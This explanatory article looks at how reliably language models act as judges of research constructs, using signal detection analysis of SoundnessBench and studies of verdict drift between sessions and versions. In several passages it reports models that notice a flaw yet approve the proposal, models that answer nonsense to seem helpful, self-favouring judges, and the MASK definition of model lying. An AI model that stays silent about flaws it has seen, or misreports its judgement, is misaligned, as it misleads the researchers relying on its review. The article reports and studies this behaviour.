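# Why language models' judgements change between versions and sessions, and how to detect a change in self-critique

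## What does it mean to rely on a model to flag bad constructs?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. This lets them answer questions, write code and comment on documents, and researchers have begun to use them as critics too. A team shows a model a hypothesis, a metric or a plan for an experiment, asks what is wrong with it, and goes ahead if the model raises no serious objection. In automated research, where software generates the hypotheses, runs the experiments and drafts the paper, this critic may be the only check. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the decision before any experiment runs the "first-gate" judgment. A mistake there can waste months of labour and a great deal of computing time.

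A language model used to flag bad constructs acts as a judge. Relying on it is awkward because the same model can judge the same item differently in a new conversation, and a new release can be stricter or more lenient than the one before. How much this matters depends on what the team wants the model to catch.

### Constructs, and how they go bad

Researchers cannot measure honesty or reasoning ability directly, the way they can measure height. Social scientists call such quantities constructs, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. Researchers have to pick something they can count and argue that it stands for the construct.

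*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks that argument into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key exactly. The claim is that a model with a high score reasons well. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim. Of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed, all from leading conferences, only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Metrics that teams invent quickly for internal use are probably no better supported.

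A bad construct is a hypothesis, metric or design that cannot support the conclusion its users want to draw from it. (Strictly, the fault often lies in the link between construct and metric, and the construct itself may be sound.) Suppose a team wants to know how honest a chatbot is. It proposes to count hedging words, such as "probably" and "I think", per hundred words of answer. The team reasons that an honest system admits when it is unsure, so more hedging means more honesty.

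There is some basis for counting hedges. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a grading rubric for honesty that lists "I guess" and "probably" among its indicators of uncertainty. But the rubric also checks whether the answer is correct, which a count of hedges can't show.

The count fails because honesty depends on whether speakers believe what they say. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it. The benchmark takes the belief from the model's consistent answers to neutral questions. By this definition, a chatbot can lie even when it hedges heavily ("the product is probably safe"), and a blunt statement can be honest.

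Hedges don't even track uncertainty consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated how confident 13 models were when they used a given phrase, across 11 datasets, measuring confidence by how rarely a model contradicted itself when asked again. For GPT-5, estimates from one dataset were off by an average of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, for new questions of the same kind, and by 0.26 on a different dataset. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) also describes the match between current models' wording and their confidence as weak. The team's metric would therefore mostly give high scores to a chatbot whose developer had told it to sound modest.

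Professionals make less obvious versions of the same mistake. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). Anyone who read the accuracy scores as honesty scores would have wrongly concluded that honesty rose too.

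### From proposal to experiment

A person or a model proposes the hedge count, and the team asks a judge for objections. If the judge objects that hedging is a matter of style and that the metric never compares the chatbot's statements with its beliefs, that objection is a flag, and the proposal goes back for revision. If the judge raises no flaw, the proposal goes on to the experiment.

A reply can also contain an objection that misses the real flaw. If the judge complains only about the sample size, the team may collect more answers and count the hedges in all of them, which only measures the wrong thing more precisely. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested model judges and recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the work violated. In their test 98% did, but the evidence against each flawed item was always in plain view, which is rarely true of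 a bad research design. A flag on a construct should likewise count only if it names the flaw.

It matters whose work the judge assesses. In self-critique, a model assesses its own proposal, either in the session where it made the proposal or in a separate one. A session is one conversation with its own context, which is the text the model has before it when it answers. A fresh session starts with none of the earlier exchange. If a model proposes the hedge count and then assesses it in the same session, its own arguments for the metric are in its context. Even a fresh session may not make the judge impartial, since Chen and colleagues list a tendency to rate their own outputs higher among the known biases of model judges.

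The two studies that look most like this workflow don't cover self-critique. Ho and colleagues had models assess research proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and Chen and colleagues had them audit restaurant recommendations attributed to an assistant. Applying these results to self-critique is an extrapolation, and the bias just mentioned gives some reason to expect a model to be more lenient with its own work.

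Answering "is this flawed?" also differs from objecting without being asked. Ho and colleagues told their models to classify each proposal as high or low in soundness. Many teams instead ask a model to write code that counts hedges, and take the lack of an objection as a good sign. But the model may have written the code without assessing the metric, and results on direct questions are a poor guide to how often it would object unasked.

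The wording of even a direct question can affect a model's answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool in a described situation was "a wise choice", and then whether it was "a mistake". Most of the 16 models tested this way were reluctant to endorse the action under either wording, but in four of them the apparent reluctance was mainly a preference for the word "No". A model with that preference would approve the hedge count when asked "is it flawed?" and reject it when asked "is it sound?".

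### The parts of a judge

A name like "Claude" or "GPT" identifies only part of the judge. The verdict depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that stay fixed afterwards. It also depends on the prompt and on the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation. Many models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

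A model's verdict also depends on chance. The model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and drawing one, and the sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) stresses that a single verdict is therefore one draw from a distribution of verdicts. Some teams fix the random seed or set the temperature to its minimum, but Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argue that this makes verdicts repeatable but not necessarily reliable. If the draw that the settings select happens to miss the flaw in the hedge count, every repetition will miss it too. These settings are also not always available. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the judges that Chen and colleagues tested, accepts no temperature setting, and its provider does not publish the default.

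Context can also change a model's judgements. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the content of the evidence constant, but varied how much detail the judge saw about the checks the assistant claimed to have made, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the option it described. With longer accounts of the checks, the most susceptible judge rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%. The labels sharply reduced false rejections but did not eliminate them. Finally, the software around a model can change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic as components that can change in this way, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour.

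A model becomes a new version when its weights change. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 are two versions in one family. Users select a version by name, using either an alias or a pinned snapshot. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different version without changing the name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update to the alias "chat-latest" on 24 June, and OpenAI updated it again on 7 October. A pinned snapshot is a name that the provider commits to keeping on the same version.

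A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a pinned snapshot. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a pinned snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from snapshot names with that generation. An alias can also refer to different models on different platforms. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "opus" refers to Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's platform and to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry.

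### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

With a set of items whose soundness the team already knows, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Item is bad | Item is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | hit | false alarm |
| **Judge passes it** | miss | correct pass |

The hit rate H is the share of bad items that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items that it flags. H means little without F. Under a prompt that told it to assume the worst, GPT-5.4 flagged every bad proposal in the set of Ho and colleagues. It flagged every sound one too. (Readers of *SoundnessBench* should note that its "false positive" is a bad proposal that the model approved, in other words a miss.)

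Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to studies of perception, turns the two rates into two more useful quantities. Imagine that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence of trouble. Sound items mostly give a little and bad items mostly give more, with some overlap, and the judge flags whatever exceeds its threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas:

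d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose the evidence from sound items has mean 0 and the evidence from bad items has mean d′, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the threshold is k. The share of sound items above k then gives z(F) = −k, and the share of bad items above k gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′, the distance between the two groups. This is the judge's discrimination, which is 0 if the judge cannot tell bad items from sound ones. The formula for c gives k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the groups. A negative c means the judge is severe and flags readily, while a positive c means it is lenient.

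Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with d′ = 2 and a threshold of 0.5. Raising only the threshold, to 1.5, gives the second row below, for 100 bad items and 100 sound ones.

| Threshold k | Bad items flagged | Sound items flagged | Correct verdicts of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93 | 31 | 162 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 69 | 7 | 162 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

The judge in the second row distinguishes bad items from sound ones as well as before, but it is more lenient and needs more evidence to flag an item. Overall accuracy is unchanged, yet 31 bad items now pass instead of 7, which is a large change for a team that treats unflagged items as approved. Factory inspectors similarly catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies for declining sensitivity would fail.

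Language models show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues compared how gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini decide when to call a software tool. The two models had nearly the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) when averaged over cases where calling the tool was right and cases where it was wrong, but one hardly ever called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

Instructions alone can move the threshold a long way. When Ho and colleagues switched Claude Opus 4.6 from a standard prompt to the severe one, its hit rate rose from 28.2% to 72.2%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 2.8% to 33.6%. As a result, c fell from 1.24 to −0.08 and d′ from 1.33 to 1.01, which means the prompt made the judge stricter and, if anything, slightly less discerning. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found much the same for system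 prompts in 13 models, although those models were deciding whether to refuse a user's request rather than criticising a metric.

The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for bad and sound items, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. Testing that assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes/no verdicts. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted graded data from three small models answering factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. When the spreads differ, d′ can change even if only the threshold has moved, so the modest drop in d′ for Opus 4.6 may be partly an artefact. Sampling temperature changed discrimination as well as the threshold, although Cacioli had expected it to change only the threshold.

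## How well do models flag bad research designs?

Most models approve most bad research plans, even when asked directly whether the plan is sound. The best evidence is SoundnessBench, in which Ho and colleagues had 12 models judge 1,099 proposals rebuilt from real papers. Under an ordinary prompt, the models flagged 26.0% of the bad proposals on average. Any drift starts from this baseline, which is so low that a model's failure to flag a plan is weak evidence that the plan is sound, even if the model hasn't changed.

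### Where the proposals and labels come from

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to the ICLR conferences of 2022 to 2026. ICLR's reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall rating. The team kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores. They labelled a paper high in soundness if its mean soundness score was at least 3 out of 4, and low if it was at most 2. They left out the papers in between, which makes the test easier than real triage, where many proposals are middling.

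Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted a hypothesis and an experimental plan from each paper, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out the results. To catch fabricated details, GPT-5.4 split each of these proposals into single claims, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked whether the paper supported each claim. A proposal stayed in the set if at least 70% of its claims had support. The final set has 641 sound proposals and 458 bad ones.

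One of the bad proposals claims that using the absolute-value function inside a neural network makes its representations more "individualized". The plan is to train small networks on images of handwritten digits, record their accuracy and loss, and look at pictures of what they have learned. Apart from those pictures, nothing in the plan measures individualization, so good accuracy would be little evidence for the claim. The reviewers gave the paper a mean soundness score of 1.0.

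The labels come from reviewers who read the whole paper, including the results, while the models saw only the plan. Reviewers may have marked a paper down for a problem in its results that no judge could have predicted from the plan. So 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. On these proposals, the models' average hit rate was 34.7% with the reviewers' labels and 35.2% with the researchers' labels. The average false-alarm rate fell from 16.5% to 8.9%. The reviewers' access to the results therefore does not fully explain the models' leniency.

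The experts were much harsher than the reviewers, though. The published percentages imply that the two groups agreed on about 260 of the 327 proposals. The experts judged 50 of the 119 highly rated proposals unsound, but judged only 17 of the 208 poorly rated ones sound. Some objections counted as false alarms in the full benchmark may therefore be fair criticisms of the plans as written.

### Lenient and strict prompts

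In the standard prompt, a "low" proposal is one with, for example, a vague hypothesis, missing controls, weak metrics or fundamental flaws, and a "high" one is clear, controlled and properly measured. The model must write a step-by-step justification before giving its verdict. The task is the same in the strict prompt, but the model must answer "low" unless the evidence for rigour is clear, and prefer "low" when information is incomplete. A short summary of a research plan is nearly always incomplete, so the strict prompt pushes the model strongly towards "low".

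The table below converts the results of Ho and colleagues into hit rates (H) and false-alarm rates (F), in per cent, and adds the d′ and c that follow from them under the standard prompt. (Their mean "false-positive rate" of 74.0% is a miss rate in these terms.)

| Model | H, standard | F, standard | d′ | c | H, strict | F, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 2.28 | 39.3 | 23.9 |
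| Kimi Linear 48B | 13.8 | 15.4 | −0.07 | 1.05 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 23.6 | 7.5 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 83.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 26.6 | 9.4 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 95.6 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 1.94 | 87.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.7 | 23.4 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 25.4 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.8 | 1.6 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 73.4 | 44.9 |
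| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7 | 1.9 | 1.22 | 1.46 | 76.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 3.9 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 89.1 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 | 5.2 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 72.2 | 33.6 |
| Mean | 26.0 | 8.2 | | | 80.1 | 63.8 |

Every model has a positive c under the standard prompt, so all of them lean towards approval. The strict prompt cuts the share of bad proposals that pass from 74.0% to 19.9%, but it also cuts the share of sound ones that pass from 91.8% to 36.2%. The models become more severe but no better at telling sound proposals from bad ones. For the ten models where neither rate is extreme under the strict prompt, d′ falls or stays about the same, and never rises by more than 0.1.

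Flaws that the reviewers overlooked are unlikely to explain most of the strict prompt's rejections of sound proposals. Ho and colleagues checked this on the sound papers that ICLR had also chosen for a talk or a spotlight. The strict prompt still rejected 61.3% of them on average, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals. However, the selection committees had seen results too.

### Which judge is better?

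GPT-5.4 has the highest hit rate under the standard prompt, more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. But it also flags a quarter of the sound proposals, while Opus flags almost none. The formula for d′ takes both into account:

GPT-5.4: z(0.646) − z(0.254) = 0.375 + 0.662 = 1.04

Claude Opus 4.6: z(0.282) − z(0.028) = −0.577 + 1.911 = 1.33

So Opus, which flags fewer proposals, is better than GPT-5.4 at telling bad proposals from sound ones. The gap of 0.30 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, at least for this prompt. The order is the same under the experts' labels. Opus flagged 35.4% of the proposals the experts called unsound and none of those they called sound, while GPT-5.4 flagged 73.4% and 30.2%.

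Opus's advantage disappears when the strict prompt makes it flag more designs. Its hit and false-alarm rates are then fairly close to those of GPT-5.4 under the standard prompt, and its d′ is about the same. Unequal spreads may explain part of the drop, but two prompts per model are too few to tell.

A team that accepts any proposal the model doesn't flag might prefer GPT-5.4. About 42% of the proposals in the benchmark are bad, compared with 35% of those Opus passes and 25% of those GPT-5.4 passes. Approval from Opus therefore only slightly lowers the chance that a proposal is bad. But when Opus does flag a proposal, it is right 88% of the time, so its flags are worth taking seriously.

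The experts can also be scored against the reviewers' labels. They flagged 92% of the poorly rated proposals and 42% of the highly rated ones, for a d′ of about 1.6. Opus has a d′ of about 1.3 on the same 327 proposals and labels, but with so few proposals that difference could easily be chance. The experts clearly differ from Opus in their threshold for flagging a proposal, which is far lower. Ho and colleagues warn that their expert judgments don't establish a ceiling for human performance, and one opinion per proposal is thin evidence. Still, much of what they call optimism bias in the best models looks like a reluctance to reject.

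Kimi Linear, one of the weaker models, flagged sound proposals slightly more often than bad ones. Ho and colleagues also tested a rule based only on proposal length. It flagged 58.5% of bad proposals and 36.7% of sound ones, giving a d′ of 0.55. This was better than Kimi Linear or Llama 3.3, though the rule had an advantage because its cut-off was set using the labelled data.

### Differences within a family

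Models from the same developer can differ greatly. GPT-4o flagged 5.5% of the bad proposals and GPT-5.4 flagged 64.6%. Most of that rise comes from the change in threshold (c). A judge with GPT-4o's discrimination (d′) of 0.69 and GPT-5.4's c of 0.14 would flag 58% of bad proposals and 31% of sound ones. GPT-5.4 itself flags somewhat more of the bad proposals and somewhat fewer of the sound ones, because its discrimination is also higher. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hit rate nearly doubled, from 13.8% to 26.0%, while d′ rose only from 1.06 to 1.12. A team that looked only at hit rates would have thought the newer Gemini was much better at telling bad proposals from sound ones. The proposals are public, so the same comparison is possible for later releases.

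Size has a similar effect. Within the Qwen3.5 family, Ho and colleagues found that the hit rate fell from 31.0% to 19.2% as models grew from 2 billion to 35 billion parameters. The false-alarm rate fell much further, from 28.2% to 7.2%. As a result, the smallest model barely separated the two groups (d′ = 0.08), while the larger one did so to some extent (d′ = 0.59). Ho and colleagues concluded that larger models become more permissive, which is true but a little misleading, because the larger model was also better at separating the groups.

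The one direct test does not support the suspicion that developers make models less critical of bad ideas by training them to be agreeable. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had a hit rate of 19.0% before the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 19.2% after it. This may not hold for models from other developers.

Access to the literature didn't help much either. ScholarEval, an automated evaluator, searches for earlier work on each method in a proposal and scores its soundness from 0 to 10. With a pass mark of 7, it flagged under 3% of bad proposals. With a pass mark of 8, it flagged 34.3% of them and 26.7% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues call this a modest improvement over plain prompting because it raised macro F1, a score that averages performance on the two classes. But macro F1 depends on where the threshold is set as well as on discrimination. ScholarEval's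 d′, which measures discrimination separately from the threshold, is only about 0.2, against 0.7 for the standard prompt on the same proposals. Both values are rough because the comparison included only 108 bad proposals, but they don't suggest that the searches helped ScholarEval tell bad proposals from sound ones.

### Memory, planted flaws and ignored objections

ICLR publishes submissions and reviews, so models may have read them in training. A model that had memorised the verdicts should have done better on the bad proposals, so any contamination would mean that the true miss rates are even higher than the measured ones. Two checks suggest that contamination had little effect. Models whose training data ended before the 2026 submissions appeared had a miss rate of 77.5% on those submissions, close to the 73.9% on the whole set. Masking the names of methods and other identifying phrases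 changed the average results by about one percentage point.

Ho and colleagues also planted flaws in 100 sound proposals by replacing the datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer had anything to do with the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions, so its verdicts clearly depend on the experimental plan. But a mismatch that crude is much easier to spot than the flaws in real proposals, of which the same model missed about a third. The team tested only one model this way and hasn't yet tried subtler defects, such as a missing baseline or test data leaking into training.

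In some misses, the model found a problem and approved the proposal anyway. One proposal was for a speech-processing system meant to need less computation than its rivals, but its metrics included no measure of computation. GPT-5.4 called the omission important but still rated the proposal highly, partly because it saw "no obvious fundamental flaws". Claude Opus 4.6 also noticed the gap but suggested that the plan might cover it implicitly. Another proposal was for a language model that supposedly needed no task-specific training, but reviewers objected that its training data included material from the test tasks. GPT-5.4 raised doubts about fairness but still approved the proposal.

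Ho and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is. They suggest that a team should read the justification as well as the verdict. The scoring gives full credit for a rejection that misses the real flaw, so the hit rates in the table are an upper limit on how often the models found that flaw.

### Objecting without being asked

Several benchmarks give models requests that contain a false or missing premise and test whether they object without being asked to. The results apply only loosely here, because none of the benchmarks uses research designs and the mistake always comes from the user, whereas in self-critique it comes from the model.

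*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often models report faults in programming problems when asked to check for them. Its benchmark, FPBench, consists of 1,800 faulty problems. Some contain misleading comments or hints, and others lack something the programmer needs, such as a constant or a key condition. Each of 15 models received the problems with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. On average, the models reported the fault 28% of the time without the instruction and 65% with it. GPT-4.1 rose from 23% to 81%, and o4-mini from 12% to 71%. Even the best model without the instruction, DeepSeek-R1, reported only 57%.

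All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but comparing them is still useful. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 both reported 23% of the faults when nobody asked. With the instruction, GPT-4 reported 50% and GPT-4.1 reported 81%. Two models from one developer can therefore report the same share of faults without the instruction and very different shares with it, so a team should test models in the way it uses them.

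The gain from asking may also be smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues gave the instruction only with faulty problems, so they couldn't measure how often it makes models object to sound ones. Given the results of the strict prompt in SoundnessBench, it probably causes some of these false objections.

Newer models do better unprompted, but not by as much as one might hope. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. In one example, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue has no information on type size. The assistant should point this out rather than recommend a book and invent the missing detail. The average detection rate was 51.5%. Two older Llama models lowered the average, but the other nine models, including GPT-5.5, all scored between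 53.8% and 60.0%.

Once a model had noticed a fault, it usually dealt with it well. On scales from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.84 for identifying the cause and 0.79 for choosing a suitable response, such as asking for clarification. Their main difficulty was noticing faults, and they found this hardest when a request left out necessary information. If the same holds for research, unprompted objections are an unreliable way to catch bad constructs, because the fault is often that something is missing, such as the comparison with beliefs that the hedge count lacks.

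The largest differences between models appear in BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions by Peter Gostev that use real technical terms but make no sense. Arena, a platform that ranks language models, reports the results for version 2. Three models grade each answer by whether it clearly rejects the question, voices some doubt but engages anyway, or treats the question as valid. The share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 reached 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share, but it is also one of the three graders, so its lead warrants some caution.

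More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results from RPCBench, where the quality of objections peaked at a moderate length of reasoning and then declined.

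A model that rejects nonsense well may still miss many bad research plans. In SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 flagged 64.6% of the bad proposals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 37.2%. BullshitBench contains only nonsense questions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark's method, adds that the scores don't separate noticing a problem from saying so bluntly. About 6% of the answers graded as accepting the nonsense contain explicit signs that the model had recognised it and tried to be helpful anyway. A model that notices a flaw and keeps quiet is no more useful to a team waiting for an objection than one that notices nothing, but scoring the two alike makes changes between versions harder to interpret. When Arena reports that Google's score fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer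 model may have become worse at spotting nonsense or just more polite about it.

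## How often does a model change its verdict in a new session?

An unchanged model can give different verdicts on the same question from one session to the next, so a different verdict from a new release may not be due to the release. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, about 14% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The rate varied widely between pairs. For half of them, the model gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time, while for a few the verdict was close to a coin toss.

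A model's verdict can change between sessions by chance, even when the model receives exactly the same text. It can also change because the text differs, for instance when one session contains the conversation in which the model designed the metric. Averaging over enough sessions removes the chance variation but not the effect of the different text.

### Where the randomness comes from

The model scores all the candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word), then draws one based on those scores. A token's probability is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is its score and T is the sampling temperature.

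Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, only "flawed" and "sound" are plausible, and "flawed" is ahead by 1 point. At a temperature of 1, the judge writes "flawed" in 73% of sessions. At 0.5 it does so in 88%, and as the temperature approaches 0 the share approaches 100%. With a lead of 5 points, the share is over 99% even at a temperature of 1. Chance therefore matters most for items on which the two verdicts have nearly equal scores.

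Most judges also write out their reasons first, so they sample hundreds of tokens before the verdict, and an early token can affect all the later ones. If a review of the hedge count happens to open with the sample size, it may never address whether hedging is related to honesty.

A model often produces different text from the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, where it always takes the token with the highest score. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

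These differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Many engineers explain the changing order by the way graphics processors work: thousands of calculations run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this isn't what happens when language models answer requests. Its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and the results matched to the last bit. They traced the variation to the way servers group requests:

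1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time, often from different users, and processes them together as a batch.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
3. To save time, the low-level routines on the processor divide up their additions differently for different batch sizes.
4. The different order changes the rounding, and so the last digits of the token scores.
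5. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, this can change which one is ahead, and the model then continues from a different token.

A user can't see or control how busy the service is. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls the draws and this variation arises in the scores before any draw (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists workflows with model judges among those that rely on the false assumption that temperature zero makes results repeatable.

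The variation is avoidable, but avoiding it makes the model slower. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 short requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the same approach. Teams that run their own models can therefore make their results repeatable, but teams that use a commercial service depend on the provider to do so.

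Besides batch size, the type and number of processors and the precision of the stored numbers also change reasoning models' answers at temperature zero, and even their accuracy, according to earlier experiments reported in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). A provider could therefore change some verdicts by moving a pinned snapshot to different hardware.

The Feynman test counted different texts, though, and two differently worded reviews can reach the same verdict.

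### Counting changed verdicts

Yagubyan's study counted verdicts directly. It used 29 tasks in areas such as writing, coding, reasoning and ethics. Each task came with two answers, and the judge had to pick the better one or declare a tie. The flip rate of a task is the share of the 50 trials that departed from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (trials with the most common verdict) / (all trials)

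| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Highest flip rate on one task | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |

(A flip rate can exceed 50% because there are three possible verdicts. On the worst task, the most common one came up in only 44% of the trials.)

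Yagubyan concludes that roughly one in seven evaluations would change if someone ran them again. That estimate is probably too low, because two runs disagree whenever one of them flips and the other doesn't. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, the probability of disagreement is 2f(1 − f), which is 24% for a task with a flip rate of 14%. Over the whole set of tasks, the rate of disagreement must be between about 14% and 25%, depending on how the flips are spread over the tasks.

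However, the tasks were deliberately hard. The two answers had average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and most judges would waver between them. The inputs also weren't identical, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would flip for that reason alone. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips at temperature zero to numerical differences on the server, but shuffling could explain at least some of them.

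The judges also scored single answers from 1 to 10, which is closer to assessing one research plan. About 45% of the variation in scores came from repeated scoring of the same answer, and a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The 45% depends partly on how similar the answers were in quality, but the margin of error doesn't. If a team flags everything below a fixed score, an item whose average score is within a point of that cut-off will pass in some sessions and fail in others.

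Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompts and settings. They report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the amount you would get by assigning the same verdicts to the items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. When verdicts have an order, such as scores from 1 to 5, alpha can give large differences more weight than small ones.

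Alpha's allowance for chance is essential when flags are rare. GPT-4o flagged about 3% of the proposals in SoundnessBench. A judge that flagged a random 3% in every session would give the same verdict on 94% of the proposals in any two sessions, but its alpha would be about 0.

On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two chatbots' conversations with a user, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, which had the highest alpha, gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. In the other 38.7%, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed. On average, two runs of Qwen 3 therefore disagreed in at least 25.8% of cases, more often than in Yagubyan's study.

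Part of the difficulty is the task itself, since human raters reached an alpha of only 0.478 with one another on the same conversations. The models were more consistent when they judged whether a summary contradicted its source, a yes-or-no question much like a flag. Alpha on that task was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

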